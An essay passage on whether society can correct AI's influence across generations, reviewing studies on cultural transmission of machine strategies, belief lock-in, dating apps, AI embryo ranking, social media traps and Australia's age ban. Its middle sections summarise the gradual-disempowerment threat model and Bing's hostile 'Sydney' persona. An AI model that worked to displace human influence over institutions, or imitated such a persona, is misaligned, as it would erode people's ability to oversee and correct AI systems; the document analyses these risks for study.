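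### A strategy that outlived the machines

Human generations are too long for most experiments, so researchers use short "generations" of players who learn a task from earlier players. In a 2022 experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people imitated a better but unintuitive solution that an AI had found, although later learners did not adopt it.

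A larger experiment had a different result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks in which each move won or lost points. The best strategy, which people tend not to use, was to accept early losses to reach the largest rewards. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were machines that had already learned the best strategy. All players in later generations were human. They saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine.

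Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In the populations that started with machines, 90% of the second generation chose a machine to learn from. In nine of these 15 populations, people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation, when no living player had met a machine. The other six had lost it by then. The 15 populations' average lead over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points just after the machines left to about 229 three generations later.

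These results show that a machine's influence can persist among people after the machine has gone. They do not show that the influence grows over generations, because no machine intervened again in later ones. The influence also depended on people being able to see who was doing well. In a computer simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the machines had no lasting effect when learners copied a random member of the previous generation. The human players could see one another's scores, but people have no such score for choices like whether to marry or stay in their home town. A machine's method of winning at Go may therefore pass down more easily than its advice on how to live. Such a method may also be more welcome, since the players who inherited the machine's strategy earned more.

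### The lock-in hypothesis

A chatbot that learns from its users and then advises them could make them too sure of what they already think. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could eventually leave a whole population with false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making her own imperfect measurements and tells the AI her current estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result back. Each person treats the result as independent evidence, although it already includes her own estimate, so she counts her opinion twice. She then gives the AI her more confident estimate, and the AI passes that confidence on to everyone else.

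Whether the error grows depends on trust. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group almost certainly never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With one AI and 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the groups approached the true number when the left-hand side was 0.9, but every group settled on a false number when it was 1.1.

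With millions of users, the condition is easy to meet only if the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the group grows. If an AI gave each of 100 users a hundredth of the weight, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the left-hand side would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust usually falls as groups grow, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from users could work against lock-in. People in the model also never talk to one another, so they can't learn from a friend that the AI is repeating their own opinion.

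The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which expressed opinions on contested subjects, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy summarised the group's opinions and presented itself as an authority. On all four subjects, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one subject, the average rose from 0.5, near the middle, to around 0.9. An accurate summary would have left the average unchanged, so the authority did more than reflect the group's opinions. But the researchers had told the models in the group to trust the authority, and real users may be harder to sway.

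Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then looked at three dates when the chat site switched to a newer version of a model, which OpenAI might have trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the three switches. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

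Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new version might be better at certain tasks, leading people to use it for a narrower range of subjects. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe. A woman who stops asking GPT-4 about religion may be just as devout as before. The data are consistent with a loop that narrows what people discuss, but they come from a single year and cannot show that any belief became harder to change, let alone that parents passed it on to their children.

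### Who pairs up

Software could also affect the next generation by influencing who becomes a parent with whom. A dating app is a recommender system that often also predicts whether the people it shows a user will like her back. The couple still choose whether to meet and stay together, but the app's ranking limits whom they can choose from. If 5,000 users live nearby and she looks at 100 profiles, the ranking has excluded 4,900 people she never had the chance to consider. If she comes to prefer the kind of man she is shown, that preference may partly be an adaptation to the options she was given.

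In research on cultural evolution, assortative mating means that parents resemble each other in their cultural traits more than two random people would. *Model 6*, a tutorial based on Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's work, includes it in transmission from parents to children. If half of all adults are religious and they pair at random, both partners will be religious in a quarter of couples, both will be secular in another quarter, and the remaining half will be mixed. If an app instead matches everyone by religiosity, half of couples will be religious and half secular.

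Sorting alone doesn't change how many children grow up religious if children always adopt a view their parents share and follow either parent equally often when the parents disagree. If half of the parents are religious, half of the children will be too. But under perfect sorting, no child grows up with parents who disagree, so a child may find it harder to imagine the other way of life. Sorting also changes the number of religious children if those in mixed families usually adopt one particular view. If 70% of them became religious, random pairing would produce a generation that was 60% religious, while perfect sorting would keep it at 50%.

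How much this effect matters depends partly on how many couples meet through apps, but judging by that number alone could exaggerate it. People already tend to marry others like themselves, and two churchgoers who met on an app might otherwise have met at church. A company could measure the effect of its ranking by randomly assigning users different rankings and checking several years later who had formed lasting couples.

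### Which embryo comes first

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) gives software a more direct role in deciding who is born. A clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory. An embryologist then usually examines the embryos under a microscope and picks the one most likely to lead to a pregnancy. Bonhomme (2026), in *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?*, reports that more than 100,000 babies were born through IVF in the United States in 2024.

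*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could make this choice as well as embryologists. The trial included 1,066 patients at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. For each patient, an embryologist chose an embryo by its appearance. The researchers then randomly assigned half the patients to receive that embryo and half to receive the one with the highest score from iDAScore, a program that analyses time-lapse images of embryos.

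| Outcome | Software chose | Embryologist chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy with a fetal heartbeat | 46.5% | 48.2% |
| Live birth | 39.8% | 43.5% |

Both differences could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the software lowered the pregnancy rate by at most 5 percentage points, but it did not show this, because the results were compatible with anything from 7.7 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The software took about 21 seconds per patient, compared with 208 for an embryologist. Vitrolife, which makes the incubators used in the trial, funded it, and the company's employees helped design the study and write the report.

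In the group assigned to the software, the software and the embryologist chose the same embryo for 66% of patients. For the other 34%, staff used the software's choice first, because the trial's rules required them to use its top-scoring embryo.

Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, argues that ranking embryos cannot change a patient's total chance of a live birth if she eventually uses every viable one, because it changes only the order in which they are used. But the order can determine which child is born, since a couple who want one baby may stop after the first success and leave the remaining embryos frozen.

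Changing which child is born amounts to steering only if the changes have a consistent direction. The software scores embryos from the same parents on their chance of producing a pregnancy. Some researchers have worried that such scores might favour one sex. In an earlier analysis, higher-scoring embryos appeared to be male more often, but Illingworth and colleagues found no significant difference in the sex ratio between the two groups. If a score favoured an inherited trait, its effect could accumulate, because children born from the selected embryos could pass the trait on.

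Newer systems leave more of the decision to people. In May 2026, the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, cleared Embryo Predict, a program that provides additional information about embryos an embryologist has already judged suitable (FDA, 2026). In LOTUS, a randomised trial of the program with 444 patients at seven American clinics, staff could override its ranking. The FDA cleared the program as substantially equivalent to an older device, which is a lower standard than proof that it produces more babies. Syfrah lists a further trial of iDAScore, which will compare how many embryo transfers patients need before a pregnancy when software sets the order and when an embryologist does.

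*AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that AI tools have done no better than embryologists at selecting embryos in randomised trials, yet one British group charges £995 a cycle for its own tool. In the Netherlands, where basic insurance covers the first three cycles, clinics may not charge patients for unproven extras, and most are cautious about AI. How a country pays for fertility care therefore partly determines how much influence software has over who is born.

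Dawn's *AI tools help choose best embryos for in vitro fertilisation* quotes a doctor at the American Hospital of Paris, which is testing one of these tools, as saying that "humans will continue to make the decisions". It also reports the view of Julian Koplin, a bioethicist at Monash University, that algorithms were beginning to decide who comes into the world. Both can be right, because an embryologist who is free to override a ranking can still accept it every time. Koplin's review did not find the ethical concerns serious enough to rule out the tools, but he thinks clinics should tell patients about the tools and ideally let patients opt out. Opting out would add little work for a clinic, since an embryologist needs only about three and a half minutes to choose by hand.

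## Whether people could refuse or reverse it

An IVF patient who refuses to let software rank her embryos loses little, whatever other patients choose. A teenager is also free to delete TikTok, but she loses more if her friends keep using it, because she misses the jokes and plans they share there.

A person has exit if they can refuse or leave a system without excessive hardship. A society has exit if it can remove, replace or change a system for everyone without excessive hardship, for example by passing a law or by organising users to leave together. One kind can exist without the other. No English pupil could opt out of the calculated exam grades in 2020, yet the government withdrew them within days. An adult can delete a social media account in minutes, but a country may find it much harder to reduce the platform's influence. The seventh premise of the argument, that nothing corrects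 AI's influence, is true only if both kinds of exit fail.

### Users who would pay to lose a platform

Economists usually assume that people benefit from a product if they would want money to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, show how this assumption can fail. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth zero to a student. Let U be the value to her of using TikTok while others use it, and N the value of going without it while others use it. She will use TikTok if U is greater than N, even if both are negative. She is in a trap when

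U > N and U < 0

For example, if U is −$10 and N is −$50, quitting alone would cost her $40, but she would gain $10 if TikTok disappeared for everyone.

The researchers measured these values in 2023 in online experiments with American college students. Their final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first asked each user how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Next, they asked how much she would need if they had also offered to pay the other participating students at her university to quit. Finally, they let her choose between leaving things as they were and having all participating students, including herself, deactivate their accounts. The researchers promised to pay the others whatever they required, so she could choose deactivation without leaving them worse off.

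The students had good reason to answer honestly. A computer would generate a payment offer, and a student selected for the study would receive that amount if it was higher than the minimum she had named. Exaggerating her minimum could not raise the payment and might lose her a deal she wanted. One of the two group versions would go ahead at a university only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of its students.

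| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | Average for TikTok users | Average for Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, after the others have also had an offer to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave, themselves included. In the model, the price of quitting alone is U − N, so the TikTok averages give

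N = −24 − 55 = −79

For the average user, going without TikTok for a month was about $79 worse if others kept using it than if nobody used it. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out.

Some students might have wanted a shutdown just because they disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. On average, users wanted those apps to exist, presumably because a driver loses nothing when other people have directions too.

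The dollar figures probably don't hold for all students. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. Still, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The experiment may also have underestimated the strength of the trap, because a shutdown at one university would leave a student's other friends online.

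None of these students gave up a chatbot, which could resemble either a map or a social network. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe is unaffected by how many others do the same, but a pupil who refuses to use it may get lower marks than classmates who use it to improve their coursework. Companies can also make refusal harder. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) warn that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Their earlier paper gives the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles that mark the sender as an outsider. They think regulators should restrict features like this.

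### How a society could lose its exit

People caught in such a trap can get out together only if a government, company or other institution responds to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could make institutions stop responding, even if no machine tries to seize power.

People keep institutions responsive explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and implicitly, because institutions need them. Employers need workers, companies need customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

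If AI replaced most human work, people would have less influence over companies and governments. Strikes would do little harm to companies that could manage without the strikers, as would boycotts by people with hardly any money to spend. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. If its police and soldiers were also automated, it would no longer depend on people who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

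Something similar could happen to culture. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human followers. The paper gives a mild early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their posts became training data, and users could later get other companies' models to behave like it with a few lines of text.

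Companies and governments might allow all this because they have to compete, even if no decision-maker wants people to lose influence. A company that has a person approve every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and it pays payroll taxes on its staff but not on its software. A country that keeps humans in charge of its economy and defence may fear falling behind one that doesn't.

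People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over. A school-leaver who thinks software will soon do all translation has little reason to spend four years studying Japanese, and universities have little reason to teach it. The country could then run short of translators before the software is good enough to replace them, and have to rely on it anyway. In the experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-5, by contrast, the learning losses arose because people who already had AI practised less.

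The economy, culture and the state might be able to correct one another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, so the policy would protect their income while weakening their political influence. Companies can also use their money to change laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

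The argument combines historical evidence with forecasts:

| Step | Evidence so far | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions respond partly because they need people | Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and states that live on oil money tend to answer less to their citizens | How much responsiveness would survive without that need |
| AI replaces people in most roles | AI already does some tasks in hiring, companionship and legal work | Replacement across nearly the whole economy and state |
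| Competition forces others to follow | Companies and states already compete to develop and use AI | That those who keep humans in charge would fail |
| People stop investing in skills | The paper offers reasoning but no measurements | The whole step |
| Influence spreads between economy, culture and state | Tobacco companies and other industries have done this | That AI would make it stronger and harder to stop |
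| The loss becomes permanent | None | The whole step |

The oil states are the closest thing to a real test of the first step, but they don't prove that a government stops listening to its citizens once it has another source of money. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. So institutions that people build while they have influence may outlast some of the conditions that produced them.

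Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the process could end in human extinction. The claim about the next generation would hold even without extinction, if today's children reached adulthood and could no longer get a harmful system changed.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in this scenario are too passive. The scenario's feedback loops all make the problem worse, but real societies also produce feedback that counteracts it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers were.

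People may also react to what they expect AI to do, long before it can do it. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development a "social singularity". If enough voters believed that AI was about to take their jobs, they could elect a government that restricted it, and the prediction might fail because people had believed it. Countries will not all follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies and public debate.

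People who depend on AI could oppose efforts to resist its control. Besides employees and investors, these might include people attached to an AI companion. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and drew comfort from them while separated from their mothers. Children and their parents might oppose a government that tried to take such robots away.

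One defence of the original scenario is that resistance works best while the people resisting are still needed. The screenwriters had leverage because studios could not easily replace them. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries may not help much either if those that restrict AI lose wealth and power to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also allow for the possibility that people will act. They propose compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic processes, but expect limits on AI to be stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

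Jedlička accepts that people could lose influence gradually for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could delay change for decades. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether people will resist while they still have the power to succeed. There are historical examples of both early and late revolts.

### Whether there is time to respond

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think AI will transform society slowly. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains their three stages. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use it is diffusion. They consider most advances in generative AI so far to be inventions, and think diffusion is far from complete. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, adds that testing a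 model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful. A model could therefore pass a law exam years before it changed how most lawyers work.

Business surveys partly support this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses data from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms tended to be larger and had about 32% of all employees. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer parts of the business, such as sales. With AI use this limited, the economy is far from able to do without people.

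Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed were using generative AI by May 2026, though only a quarter of users used it daily. People can turn to AI for advice and companionship without a firm having to reorganise its work, so AI could influence how children make friends well before it changes their parents' jobs.

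Slow change can also be harmful. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a transformation can arrive gradually and still be different in kind from earlier ones. Gradual disempowerment does not require fast change. A child born in 2026 will turn 18 in 2044, so a technology that took 15 years to spread might seem slow to an economist but would still arrive during her childhood. Slow diffusion gives people more time to notice problems and pass laws, but this weakens premise 7 only if they use that time.

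### Whether institutions ever responded

People may also have less influence to lose than the scenario implies. Governments have seized property, enforced racial discrimination and ignored complaints, including those Dutch parents made for years about the childcare benefits scandal. If institutions have always served the powerful, AI might change only which powerful people they serve.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for people has limited how badly institutions can treat them, because a state that starves its workers and soldiers eventually collapses. They don't claim that institutions are just or satisfy everyone. The need for people can also lead institutions to treat them better. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. Much else changed in that time, so the cases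 are suggestive at best.

This doubt weakens the story of decline more than it weakens premise 7. If institutions never responded much to people, AI would take little influence away from them, but there would also be little reason to expect institutions to correct it. The best evidence on this comes from what happens when a government tries to protect children from a system that most of them already use.

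### Australia's age limit for social media

Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from social media when its law took effect on 10 December 2025. Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* describes the rules. Ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts and can face penalties of up to A$54.6 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty. Online games and standalone messaging apps are exempt, and none of the ten platforms is primarily a chatbot.

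The law does what students in the American experiment could not do on their own, which is to tell everyone to leave at once. But in the first three months, most children didn't leave. Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026) reports the results of an evaluation by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety:

| Under-16s in Australia | Before the law | Three months after |
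|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using social media fell by only about a twentieth. Subtracting the first row from the second shows that at least 39% of children were using the platforms without an account of their own after the law took effect, compared with at least 34% before. The law doesn't forbid this, because it applies to accounts, not viewing. A child without an account may see a less personalised feed, which could influence her less, but the figures don't show whether this happened.

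Evasion often took little effort. Enikos' *Αυστραλία*, a Greek news report on the same evaluation, says about half of the children who kept their accounts had never had their age checked. Others had accounts that already listed an age over 16, or the platform's software wrongly estimated that they were old enough. About 58% of children still used social media at least daily, compared with about 60% before. Use of messaging apps and gaming platforms increased, while time spent on sport, music and friends hardly changed.

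Parents also became less aware of what their children did online, according to The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*. A parent who doesn't know about an account can't help with problems on it. Children may have become more secretive once the platforms were off limits, though the report gives no reason for the change.

Encouragingly, Anadolu reports that fewer children said they were afraid of missing out, the fear that kept many American students on TikTok. If this fear keeps declining, leaving may become easier for the children who remain. But a girl who obeys the law while four-fifths of her age group stay online is still in much the same position as a student who quits alone.

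Later reports had similar findings. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a study that found 85% of children aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months after the law took effect. That group is older than the one eSafety surveyed, so the figure does not show that use had risen again. In June 2026, the government announced plans to double the maximum penalty. As the law's first anniversary approached, Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s (*Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, The Straits Times, 2026). Regulators said that many teenagers were still using the platforms. Both statements can be true because a child can have several accounts or open a new one after losing an old one.

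It is too early to call the law a failure. The most detailed results cover only its first three months and come from the first report of a two-year study. The regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, compared the law to compulsory seatbelts, which also drew objections when Australia introduced them in the 1970s. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, pointed out that minimum drinking ages don't achieve full compliance either. Children who are now five may be easier to keep off the platforms than teenagers who already had accounts, because they have no account to lose and may have fewer friends online. If so, the law's main effect will take years to appear.

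### How far premise 7 holds

The British government reversed the exam grades, and Australia got some children off social media, so the premise that nothing corrects AI's influence is not literally true. A more plausible version is that correction will usually be too weak or too late. Australia's first year fits that version but the exam reversal does not, and the differences between the two cases suggest when correction is likely to work.

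The English government controlled the grades, pupils wanted them changed, and teachers had already submitted their own grades, which could be used instead. Australia's government had to rely on companies that profit from young users to remove them, and many of the children wanted to stay. AI companions are more like social media, because companies run them for profit, users may be fond of them, and a lonely child may have no good replacement. Automated scores used by a public office are more like the grades, as long as the office still employs people who can make the decisions.

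Australia has not yet tested what would happen if nearly all children left a platform together, because most stayed. No country has become so dependent on AI that its economy and government could not run without it, so none has had to remove it under those conditions. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the most worrying part of premise 7, that the loss of control would be permanent.

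People could at least find out whether they are approaching that point. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. These figures would show how much people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. To test that, a government could regularly have staff do a sample of the work without AI, much as the colonoscopy researchers tested doctors without their software. If they could no longer do it, the government would need to train people before it could safely switch the system off.
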